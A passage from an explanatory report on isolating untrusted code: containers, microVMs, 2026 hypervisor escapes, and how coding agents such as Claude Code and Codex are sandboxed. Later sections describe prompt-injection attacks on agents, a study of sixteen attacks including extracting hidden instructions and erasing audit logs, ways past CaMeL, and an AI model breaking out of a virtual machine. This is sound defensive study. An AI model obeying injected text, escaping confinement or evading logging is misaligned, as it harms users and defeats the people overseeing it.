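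AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) lists user namespaces as one way an ordinary user could reach a group of later flaws in the kernel's networking code. Root.cz's *OVSwrap je chyba linuxového jádra umožňující získat roota skrz Open vSwitch* describes another flaw, this time in Open vSwitch, a component that connects virtual machines to networks. The component didn't need to be running already, because the kernel could load it automatically.

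Linux distributions have disagreed about how much to restrict user namespaces. Debian stopped ordinary users from creating them until its 2021 release, while Ubuntu added a restriction in 2024. An ordinary program on Ubuntu can still create a user namespace, but it gets none of root's powers inside unless an AppArmor profile permits them. The security company Qualys found three ways around this restriction in 2025.

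These restrictions affect browsers because Chrome's Linux sandbox uses user namespaces to give each renderer an empty file tree. Most people don't notice, because Ubuntu supplies profiles for common browsers installed in the usual places. But if a developer unpacks a copy of Chromium in a home directory, it may fail to start, and a common response is to run it with the sandbox turned off. Doing so gets around a rule meant to protect the kernel from local users, but it also removes the barrier between web pages and the user's files. Chrome's older set-user-ID helper avoids the restriction, but it adds another program that runs as root.

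Much of the dispute is about who may create user namespaces, which an administrator can decide separately from whether containers use them. Docker's service already runs as root, so it can set up a user namespace for each container even if ordinary users can't create their own. Its seccomp filter also stops programs inside the container from creating more. On a server with no browser and no ordinary users, restricting user namespaces in this way sacrifices very little. The choice is harder on Alice's laptop, because blocking ordinary users from creating them would weaken her browser's sandbox, while allowing it would weaken her kernel's protection from the programs she runs.

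### gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker

Google released gVisor in 2018. It puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. When Alice's viewer makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and does most of the work with its own code for files, memory and networking. It needs the host kernel for some of this, but a seccomp filter limits gVisor to a much smaller set of system calls than an application would use.

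gVisor performs the action itself, which avoids the gap between check and action that Janus had. Its kernel is written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. To escape, the stranger's code would have to take over gVisor and then find a host kernel bug that it could reach through the remaining calls. But programs that make many system calls or open many files run noticeably slower in gVisor, and some may not work because they use features it doesn't have.

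Kata Containers and Firecracker use virtual machines, which are older than Unix. Randal traces the term to a 1964 IBM research report, in which a "virtual machine" was little more than a separate area of memory. IBM's next systems could run a complete operating system in each virtual machine, and by the early 1970s VM/370 did so with an overhead of 10–15%, according to one study. Interest faded when manufacturers left the necessary hardware support out of smaller computers, and when personal computers reduced the need to share machines. It revived in 1997 with Disco, a Stanford project whose developers later founded VMware. Xen, from Cambridge, followed in 2003. It precisely tracked what each customer used, which led directly to Amazon's rented servers. Intel and AMD then added hardware that runs a guest system's code directly and interrupts it at sensitive instructions, and in 2007 KVM made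 this available in Linux.

Kata runs each container, or each pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together), in its own virtual machine. The viewer's system calls go to a Linux kernel inside that machine, so a flaw such as Copy Fail would give the stranger control of that kernel and not the host's. In the arrangement Randal describes, Kata relies on KVM and on QEMU, a program that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. Most of QEMU's code imitates hardware that a container never uses.

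Amazon's Firecracker is a much smaller replacement for QEMU. It began as a copy of Google's crosvm, and both are written in Rust to prevent memory errors. A Firecracker virtual machine has little more than a network connection, a disk, a channel to the host and a text console. Such a stripped-down virtual machine is called a microVM. Firecracker also comes with a "jailer", which puts the Firecracker process itself in namespaces, changes its root directory, removes its privileges and applies a seccomp filter.

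| Design | Startup | Extra memory | What must still work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | About as fast as an ordinary container, since no kernel has to boot | Typically tens of megabytes | gVisor's kernel, and the host kernel behind a short list of calls |
| Kata with QEMU | Usually up to about a second longer | About 160 MB per pod in its standard Kubernetes settings | QEMU, KVM and the host kernel code behind the virtual devices |
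| Firecracker | At most 125 ms to boot the guest, by its specification | At most 5 MB for a small machine, plus what the guest's kernel uses | Firecracker, KVM and the host kernel code behind the virtual devices |

Slow startup comes more from particular virtual machine software than from virtual machines in general. Randal cites an experiment in which a few low-level changes to Xen let its virtual machines start 50 to 200 times faster than Docker containers.

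### Are virtual machines safer?

Most engineers think virtual machines isolate programs better than containers, and their argument is strong. A guest's system calls never reach the host's kernel directly. An attacker usually has to become root in the guest and then find another flaw among the relatively few operations a guest can request from the host. Supporters add that the code behind those operations is shorter than a full kernel and so easier to check.

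Randal doubts the assumption that virtual machines are adequately secure. Virtual machine software has grown larger and more complicated, and it has its own record of flaws. Perez-Botero and colleagues classified the flaws found in Xen and KVM between 2008 and 2012. The most common route of attack was device emulation, the imitation of hardware, which accounted for 34% of the flaws in Xen and 40% in KVM. Code inside a virtual machine could trigger most of the flaws (71% and 66%), and most gave the attacker control at or near the level of the host (80% and 76%).

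These percentages describe how virtual machines fail, but they don't show whether virtual machines fail less often than containers. They are a good reason to remove virtual devices, as Firecracker's designers did. Neither virtual machines nor containers are consistently safer against hardware flaws. Meltdown, a relative of Spectre, let a program in a container read the host kernel's memory but didn't work from inside a virtual machine. Another relative, L1TF, was especially bad for virtual machines, because an ordinary program in one guest could read the memory of the host and of every other guest.

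Randal wrote in 2019. In 2026 researchers disclosed several flaws that could let a guest reach its host:

| 2026 | Where the flaw was | What the attacker needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Firecracker's code for virtual devices | Root in the guest, plus an unusual setup to run code on the host | A new version of Firecracker |
| July (Januscape) | KVM | Root in the guest, on a host that lets guests run their own virtual machines | A new host kernel, or turning that option off |
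| October (PwnEscape) | The host kernel's networking code | Control of a guest that can send packets | A new host kernel |
| November | KVM on AMD processors | The same as for Januscape | A new host kernel, or turning that option off |

The November flaw came from an incomplete fix in 2022. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* reports that researchers used the flaw to read about 127 GB of memory on one of the cloud company DigitalOcean's hosts. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747*, the April flaw affected none of Amazon's own services. Januscape had been in the kernel for 16 years, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*.

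PwnEscape was a flaw in the host kernel's ordinary networking code, not in KVM or Firecracker. A guest can leave the host to finish calculating a packet's checksum, a number used to detect errors, and tell it where in the packet to write the result. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) explains that the host kernel accepted this position without checking it against the packet's header. The fix adds that check. Containers also use this code, which was about 18 years old, so a guest with its own kernel still depended on some of the same host code as a container.

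The researcher, Paulos Yibelo, showed that the flaw leaked host memory from the live service of Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in Firecracker. On his own machine, he also ran code as root on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* notes that he ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, which Amazon advises against for real services. The jailer limits an attacker who has taken over the Firecracker process, but it might not have been enough here, because PwnEscape also allowed writes to the host kernel's memory, and the jailer's restrictions depend on that kernel.

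The newer evidence still favours virtual machines over containers. An attacker in a container could use Copy Fail or GhostLock with default settings, while two of the three host kernel flaws in the table required an option that many operators can turn off. *Dirty Frag*, an informal comparison posted on Hacker News, tried one of the year's kernel exploits in a container and in a microVM. In the microVM, the exploit corrupted only the guest kernel's page cache. Rewards also support this view, since Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*.

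But Randal was right not to take the security of virtual machines for granted, and the choice of virtual machine matters. In a test described in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an AI model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine based on QEMU and KVM, but from Firecracker it only crashed the host. High rewards may also be a weaker sign of difficulty than they used to be, since Yibelo's team spent under $700 on the AI model that did much of its research.

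Some companies use both kinds of boundary. Vercel runs each customer's program in a container inside a microVM, and according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, Vercel counts only the microVM as the security boundary. The extra kernel doesn't protect against configuration errors. If an administrator shares Alice's home directory with the virtual machine and lets programs there read it, the stranger's code can read her key without exploiting either kernel.

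## How are AI agents confined with these mechanisms today?

Most makers of AI agents confine the commands an agent runs, using the accounts, process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines described above. They usually leave the model and the software that drives it outside this confinement. Products differ mainly in how much of the user's computer a confined command can still read and in who may allow a command to run unconfined.

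### From the model's request to a running command

Suppose Alice asks a coding agent on her laptop to find out why a test in her project fails. The model runs on its maker's servers and can only produce text. The agent software, an ordinary program on her laptop, turns some of that text into actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a command on Linux with the sandbox turned on goes through these steps:

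1. The model requests the shell command `npm test`.
2. The agent software compares the command with Alice's permission rules. A rule can forbid the command or require her approval.
3. The agent software starts the command through bubblewrap, a small tool that builds a sandbox from namespaces. The command can write to the project directory and a temporary directory, and its network namespace has no connection to the outside.
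4. The command starts other programs, which inherit the same limits.
5. If one of them needs to download something, it connects to a proxy, a go-between that the agent software runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the destination against a list, and Alice may get a question about a name that isn't on it.
6. The agent software sends the command's output to the model, which produces its next request.

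The operating system applies the limits in steps 3 and 4 regardless of why the model requested the command. If the stranger's file leads the model to request a different command, that command runs under the same limits. The trusted computing base for this boundary therefore excludes the model but includes the agent software, because the agent software runs with all of Alice's rights and determines what to sandbox.

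The sandbox also covers less of the agent than its name suggests, as Anthropic's documentation explains:

| Part of the agent | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | The sandbox, enforced by the operating system |
| Built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages | Permission rules, checked by the agent software |
| Local tool servers (add-on programs that give the agent more abilities) and automatic scripts | Only Alice's own rights |

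If Alice blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, Claude Code's built-in reading tool can still open it unless she also writes a permission rule. She can close this gap by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

By default, a sandboxed command can read almost everything on Alice's computer, including her SSH key, because Claude Code has no built-in list of secret files to block. Alice can block access to the key herself, but then git can't use it from inside the sandbox either.

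Secrets that a program sends in its requests, such as access tokens, can be protected better, because the program doesn't need to hold them. Claude Code can give the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token on requests to approved destinations. For git, the cloud version of Claude Code uses a proxy outside the sandbox that checks, for instance, that the agent is pushing to the right branch before attaching the real credential. OpenSSH's monitor likewise signed messages for a child process that couldn't read the private key.

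### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally had no sandbox. It could read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could judge a command. But users approved about 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each, an effect called approval fatigue. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the 93% doesn't by itself show carelessness, but a long run of harmless requests teaches people to approve without reading.

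A sandbox reduces how often an agent must ask the user for approval, because commands that can do little damage can run without it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer permission prompts in the company's own use. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, or how many of them a tired user would have approved.

Alice still sees some prompts. The most important one comes when a command fails inside the sandbox, and the model may ask to run it again outside. In the ordinary mode Alice has to approve this, so if she has stopped reading the prompts, she can give up all of the sandbox's protection with one click. A setting turns these retries off.

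Anthropic also offers a mode in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but lets through about 17% of actions that go beyond the agent's task. Anthropic recommends it as an extra layer of protection, not a substitute for a sandbox.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argued in its 2025 post that a sandbox has to limit both files and the network, because either limit fails without the other. Suppose the stranger's file contains an instruction that Alice's agent follows. If nothing limits the network, the agent can read her SSH key and send it to the stranger. If the sandbox limits only the network, the agent can't send the key directly, but it can change a file that Alice's shell runs at startup. The next time she opens a terminal, the stranger's code runs outside the sandbox with her normal network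 access.

A ban on reading the key would protect it without any network rule, but the agent has to read Alice's project to work on it. If the project is confidential, only a network limit can keep the agent from sending it out.

Claude Code's sandbox applies the argument about startup files even inside the project directory. A sandboxed command can't change shell startup files, the scripts that git runs automatically, or Claude Code's own settings. By default, though, a command can read the key, so the list of approved destinations is often all that stops it from sending the key off the laptop. The proxy can normally read only the destination's name, not the encrypted contents, so an attacker may be able to misuse a destination that Alice has approved.

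The network limit also has to be switched on. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which models under test reached real outside systems because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet.

### Process sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses much the same mechanisms as Claude Code. On Linux both rely on bubblewrap, and on macOS both use Seatbelt, a sandbox framework built into the system. Their defaults in autumn 2026 were:

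| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| What a command can read | Almost everything | Almost everything |
| Where it can write | The project and a temporary directory | The project |
| Network | No destinations until the user approves them | None unless the user turns it on |
| Windows | Only through Windows's Linux subsystem | A sandbox of its own |

OpenAI applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Claude Code's users have to turn theirs on, and if a required tool is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless someone has configured it to stop. Saltzer and Schroeder would have called this an unsafe default. It was probably chosen for convenience, since a refusal to start would annoy people who only wanted to try the program.

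Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict user namespaces, which Bubblewrap needs, so Alice has to add an AppArmor profile for Bubblewrap before Claude Code's sandbox will work.

Some developer tools, such as Docker, don't work inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests exempting only the Docker commands a project needs. An exempted command runs with all of Alice's rights, and it may read its instructions from a project file that the agent can edit, in which case it can become a confused deputy for the agent.

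### Separate accounts on Windows

Until OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows, Codex users there either approved nearly every command or let the agent do whatever they could do themselves. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why Windows's existing features weren't suitable. Windows's own sandbox for apps requires the developer to know in advance what a program will need, but a coding agent may start any program on the machine. A disposable virtual machine would have cut the agent off from the user's real project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include one. Integrity levels, which Chrome uses as an extra layer, would have required making the project writable by every low-integrity process on the computer.

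OpenAI's first version used a restricted token, as Chrome does, but applied the second check only to writes. OpenAI created an identity called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write to the project. A command could then write only where both Alice and that identity were allowed to. This worked for files and didn't require administrator rights.

Blocking network access was harder. Without administrator rights, the developers could only change the settings that tell programs how to connect, pointing them to a dead address. Any program that ignored those settings and opened its own connection would get through. Windows Firewall can block traffic, but it identifies the sender by user account or by program, and it can't match the invented identity in a restricted token. A rule against Alice's account would have cut off Alice, and a rule against Python would have cut off her own Python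 scripts.

So the current version of Codex runs the agent's commands under a different account from the user's. During setup, which now needs an administrator's approval, Codex creates two local accounts. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one but does not restrict the other. Windows wouldn't reliably let a program running under the user's account start a process with another account's restricted token, so Codex first starts a small helper under the sandbox account, and the helper starts the command.

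By default, a new account can't read Alice's personal folder, for the same reason Bob can't. Codex is supposed to read what Alice can read, so the setup program grants the new accounts access to her folder and several others. The separate accounts do little to hide her files, but they are useful because the firewall can block them without blocking Alice's own account.

Microsoft has been adding accounts for agents to Windows. Microsoft (2025) announced that an agent acting for a user would get its own standard account and a contained "agent workspace", and that the feature would be off by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes the workspace as a separate Windows session, which uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine.

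Microsoft then built a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers, which became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026. Developers list the files and network access that an agent needs, and Windows enforces the list. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four types of container:

- Process containers are the lightest, and suit short pieces of generated code.
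- Session containers give the agent its own account, desktop and clipboard, so that it can use ordinary apps for a long time without disturbing the user.
- Linux containers run development tools through Windows's Linux subsystem.
- MicroVMs, for the riskiest work, were still experimental in October.

The session container also separates the agent from the user's keyboard and mouse, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Chrome put its renderers on a hidden desktop partly to separate them from the user's input in the same way.

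Process containers on Windows can also log actions that break their rules, whether they enforce those rules or let everything through. This should help developers find permissions an agent is missing, but not ones it has but doesn't need. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) lists Codex and GitHub Copilot among the first supported agents, with support for Anthropic's planned. Controls that would let a company distinguish an agent's activity from its employee's were still to come.

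### Containers and virtual machines for agents

When someone uses Claude on the claude.ai website, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers rather than on the user's computer, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. Anthropic uses the container to protect its own machines and to keep customers from harming one another, much as the hosting companies used jails. This limits the damage well, but the agent can't work on files on the user's computer.

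Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needs access to the user's files. Anthropic runs it in a virtual machine on the user's computer so that users don't have to approve shell commands, which they can't be expected to judge. The virtual machine contains the folders the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay outside it, in the operating system's password store. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

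At first the agent software also ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic moved the agent software out and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some need to communicate with programs on the host. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards but can't watch live.

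Docker Sandboxes, released in January 2026, puts a coding agent in a microVM on the developer's own machine instead of an ordinary Docker container. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) found that Docker Sandboxes came with most of the major coding agents already installed, stored secrets for them, and let the user see which sites an agent contacted and block any of them while the agent ran. The product is free, but its source code isn't public.

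On servers, the Kubernetes project's Agent Sandbox gives each agent its own pod. An administrator can run that pod under gVisor or Kata Containers to isolate it more strongly. For developers who run agents for several customers, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends virtual machines, with a separate environment for each user whose data the others must not see.

### Sandlock

A virtual machine or container suits an agent that works in one environment for an hour. Some agents run dozens of short commands a minute, many of which finish in a fraction of a second. Starting a container for each command would take longer than running the command. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for this case that needs neither root privileges nor a container image.

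Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to give the kernel, in advance, the rules that don't depend on what a command does while running, such as which directories it may read. Other decisions depend on values known only while the command runs, such as the address it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a small process outside the sandbox.

When a command tries to connect to a server, the supervisor checks its own copy of the address and makes the connection itself, which avoids the gap between check and use that Janus had. For the same reason, Sandlock leaves decisions about file paths to Landlock instead of the supervisor's callbacks. If Sandlock can't make a decision safely, it refuses the call.

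Wang and Zheng measured the cost on one workstation:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Write requests per second to Redis, a database | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Sending a short message and getting a reply | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The last row shows how much time the supervisor adds, since it has to handle every message when a rule depends on the destination. An extra 35 microseconds hardly matters to an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for each reply from its model.

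Sandlock also passed all ten checks of its rules, such as whether it blocks a program from reading a file outside the permitted directories. These checks show that the rules work as written, but they don't test whether an attacker could escape. Wang and Zheng don't intend Sandlock to stop attacks that exploit kernel bugs, and they still recommend a microVM for a machine that runs hostile code for many customers. Sandlock's memory limits, which the supervisor enforces by counting requests, are also weaker than those of cgroups.

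A more unusual feature lets a developer split a task into stages that are joined by pipes and have different rights. One stage, with no network access, could read the stranger's file and pass a summary to another stage that can use the network but can't open Alice's files. The kernel would enforce the split even if the first stage followed the stranger's instructions. But it wouldn't check the summary, so the first stage could still pass on misleading text.

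### SideKernel, and how few people use a sandbox

Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those users, 26 (38%) currently ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never done so. Among the 35, 21 had never considered it, and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

The sample probably overstates sandbox use, because Prasakis recruited people through a professional network and a university course, and a third of the agent users worked in security. But the survey may have missed some sandboxes. Seven of the 35 said one reason was that their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so at least some people who "never used one" were relying on one. The 38% is best read as a rough figure for people who had deliberately set up an isolated environment.

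The 33 current and former users complained most often about setting up their tools again inside the sandbox (8 people), connecting to local programs over the network (8), and sharing files with the sandbox (7). Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM for Claude Code on macOS, to remove these obstacles. One command starts a virtual machine that contains the current directory. Installed packages can carry over to later sessions, and the Mac can automatically reach servers that the agent starts.

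Claude's credentials stay on the Mac, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere, it can request access, which the user approves in a window outside the virtual machine. Dragging a file into the session also brings up this window. Chrome's file picker is neater because choosing a file also grants permission to use it. A switch blocks all outside traffic except to Claude's servers, but the user can't allow a list of other sites, so an agent that has to download packages needs access to the whole internet.

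In a comparison of 23 features, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, while three other microVM sandboxes had 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and chose the tests to match the complaints SideKernel was built to fix, so the tie is little evidence of which is better. The tests measured convenience, not resistance to attack, and nobody had formally reviewed SideKernel's security. But convenience affects security directly, because a sandbox that is on by default, like Codex's, would probably do more for the 21 people who had never considered one than a stronger sandbox they would have to install.

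## Which risks remain when an agent's sandbox holds?

An agent can do serious harm with only the files, credentials and network addresses that its user gave it, and a sandbox is designed to let the agent use them. Suppose a stranger reports a bug in software that Alice maintains for her employer, and attaches a file describing it. Alice asks her coding agent to fix the bug and publish the new version. To publish, the agent has to log in to her employer's code server, so this time it needs her SSH key. She lets sandboxed commands use the key and adds the server to the approved destinations.

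The stranger's file also includes a paragraph written for the agent, in which the stranger presents a few extra lines of code as part of the fix. Those lines send customers' passwords to the stranger. The agent adds them to the project and publishes the result. To do this, it reads a file Alice wanted it to read, writes to a directory she wanted it to change, and connects to an approved server with the right key. None of these steps crosses the sandbox's boundary, so running the agent in a microVM would not prevent the attack.

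A proxy that keeps the key outside the sandbox would stop the stranger from copying the key and using it later, but it would still approve this upload, since the upload goes to the right server and the right branch. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there.

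### Prompt injection as a confused deputy problem

Alice's agent is a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler was when a user got it to overwrite the billing file. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to prompt injection "in the original sense", because untrusted input induces a process to use authority it holds for someone else. Like Tymshare's operating system, the kernel can't determine whose purpose a request serves. It also can't check the stranger's rights, because the stranger has no account on the machine.

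Hardy's remedy, object capabilities, only partly works for agents. It suits the compiler because the compiler's code fixes which handle each line uses. In an agent, the model chooses which handle to use, and for what, after reading the stranger's text. If Alice gives her agent a handle that can publish only to one project, the stranger can't get the agent to publish to another, but can still influence what it publishes to that one.

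An attacker also has more influence over an agent than over the compiler. The user at Tymshare could choose a file name, and the compiler then handled that file as it always did. Injected text can lead a model to take steps that nobody planned. A patient programmer could have found the compiler's flaw by checking every place where it wrote a file, but a model has no list of such places to check.

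Processors once had a similar problem because they keep code and data in the same memory. Attackers could supply code where a program expected data and get the processor to run it. Operating systems now mark areas of memory as either writable or executable. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out that language models have no reliable equivalent. Alice's request and the stranger's file reach the model as text in the same context, the material it is working from, so it may mistake one for the other.

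Some models follow injected instructions far less often than others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 test cases with injected instructions against each of five models without special protection. The attacks worked 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5. But these were fixed attacks from a public benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested.

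### Four agents and sixteen attacks

Pirch and colleagues want agents to stay secure even when the model is fooled, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do. They therefore treat the model as an untrusted user and the agent software as the kernel. In this analogy, tools, such as one that sends email, correspond to system calls. Skills, which are add-ons containing instructions and sometimes programs, correspond to ordinary programs, and the model's context corresponds to memory.

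They used this comparison to design 16 attacks on four open-source assistants. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, connects to email, calendars and chat, and can install new skills. IronClaw reimplements the same idea with more attention to security, and Nanobot is a minimal version with a core of under 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container with a network filter.

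The attacker in each test was either someone allowed to send the agent messages or the supplier of a malicious skill. Pirch and colleagues restored a clean virtual machine before every run and monitored the agent from the kernel, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it had done. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of those that applied to each agent.

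| Category | What the attacks try to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interface | Get the agent to run commands found in a file, or a program it has just downloaded | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Process isolation | Read or change data belonging to other users, other skills or the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | Change the agent's code or settings, or read its hidden instructions and credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
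| Network filtering | Message an outsider, or fetch any web address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| System logging | Erase the record or evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing worked well against the five attacks it was meant to stop. Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default but was turned on by the researchers, stopped all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one through because of a small mistake, while OpenClaw, which used no sandbox by default, stopped none. IronClaw's low total of successful attacks is partly due to four of the attacks targeting features it lacks.

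None of the four agents stopped an attacker from reading another user's data or from sending messages to outsiders. To get the data, the attacker asked the agent for a secret that another user had told it. The agent had legitimate access to both users' conversations, so a sandbox around the whole agent would not block the request. Hosting companies had the same problem when several customers shared one machine, but here the users share a single program. An assistant that messages people at its owner's request is doing its job, but none of the agents kept other people from making the same request.

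These results depend partly on the model. The main tests used Qwen3.5, a model with freely available weights. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 worked. They had kept the wording unchanged to save money, and they think better-crafted attacks would have worked more often. On IronClaw, 6 of the 7 still worked. The perfect score against OpenClaw was therefore due in good part to how readily Qwen3.5 complied, which makes the IronClaw result better evidence about the agent software.

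The tests also used mostly default settings, one messaging service per agent and only direct attacks, so an agent that blocked all 16 attacks could still be vulnerable to others. Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which they consider more tightly controlled.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

All four assistants put the output of every tool into the same context, where it can influence whatever the model does next. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own context, containing only the data it needs. Willison (2023) had already suggested using two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Chrome separates its browser process from its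 renderers in much the same way.

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this pattern. Suppose Alice asks an agent to find Bob's email address in some shared notes and send him a confidential contract. The privileged model turns her request into a short program before anything opens the notes:

```
notes   = read_file("notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
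send_email(to=address, attachment="contract.pdf")
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. If the stranger writes "also send Alice's SSH key" in the notes, this may fool the quarantined model, but the model can only return a value for `address`. The program has no step that reads the key, and the stranger can't add one.

The stranger could instead write a false address for Bob in the notes. The program would run as planned and send the contract to the stranger. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL deals with this by attaching two labels to every value. One records the value's sources, and the other lists who may read it. When a value is computed from other values, its labels depend on theirs. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the labels against a policy. A policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient be allowed to read the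 attachment, in which case CaMeL would refuse to send the contract to the stranger's address.

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies, and each policy applies to a single tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket closed or escalated before the agent finishes. CaMeL has no natural way to express this requirement, because no single call violates it. A plan may also run for a long time before CaMeL blocks its last step. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before the plan starts.

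CaMeL would help Alice less with publishing the bug fix. The stranger's file couldn't add a step to the plan, such as publishing to a different project. But the quarantined model has to read the file to write the fix, and the stranger's extra lines could end up in the fix. A policy could block publishing anything derived from the file, but that would also block a legitimate fix, so Alice would have to read the code and approve it herself.

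### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends, and what it costs

The protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague named Julie a summary of some job applicants. They hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. The agent in charge then put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added the email the instruction asked for.

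The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and enforcing the separation in software. Across five models, attacks in their benchmark succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it alone, and 0% with the fix.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found another limit when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so its plan has to include branches for everything that might appear there, such as a cookie notice. In an attack they call branch steering, an attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. If the quarantined model mistakes it for a real one, the plan follows its branch for closing the notice, and the click opens the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies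 are hard to apply to clicks because the danger of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

Agents also finish fewer tasks under CaMeL, since a plan written in advance can't adapt to surprises. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest. The fix for communication between agents lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average. The agents that use a screen lost more, keeping at most 57% of the performance of unprotected leading models.

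*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a less favourable result for CaMeL, which let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent, which control an agent's tool calls in other ways, each completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran this test themselves and had to adapt CaMeL's code for it, so it may understate what CaMeL can do. Tracking data also takes time and money. Another system, described in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), cost 2.9 times as much to run as an unprotected agent and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

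CaMeL's losses are smaller with stronger models, which suggests they will keep shrinking as models get better at planning. But better planning won't help when the right next step depends on information that only the untrusted text contains.

### Which websites Chrome's agent may use

Site Isolation doesn't stop an agent from carrying data between the websites it uses. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits this with Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep one list of origins whose pages the agent may read and another whose pages it may also click and type on.

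Suppose Alice asks the agent to add the ingredients from a recipe site to her shopping cart on her grocer's site. The recipe site goes on the first list, the grocer's site on the second and her bank's site on neither. If a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to transfer money, the browser won't let the agent act on the bank's site. The agent also never sees ads that the recipe page embeds from unlisted origins, so instructions in those ads can't reach it.

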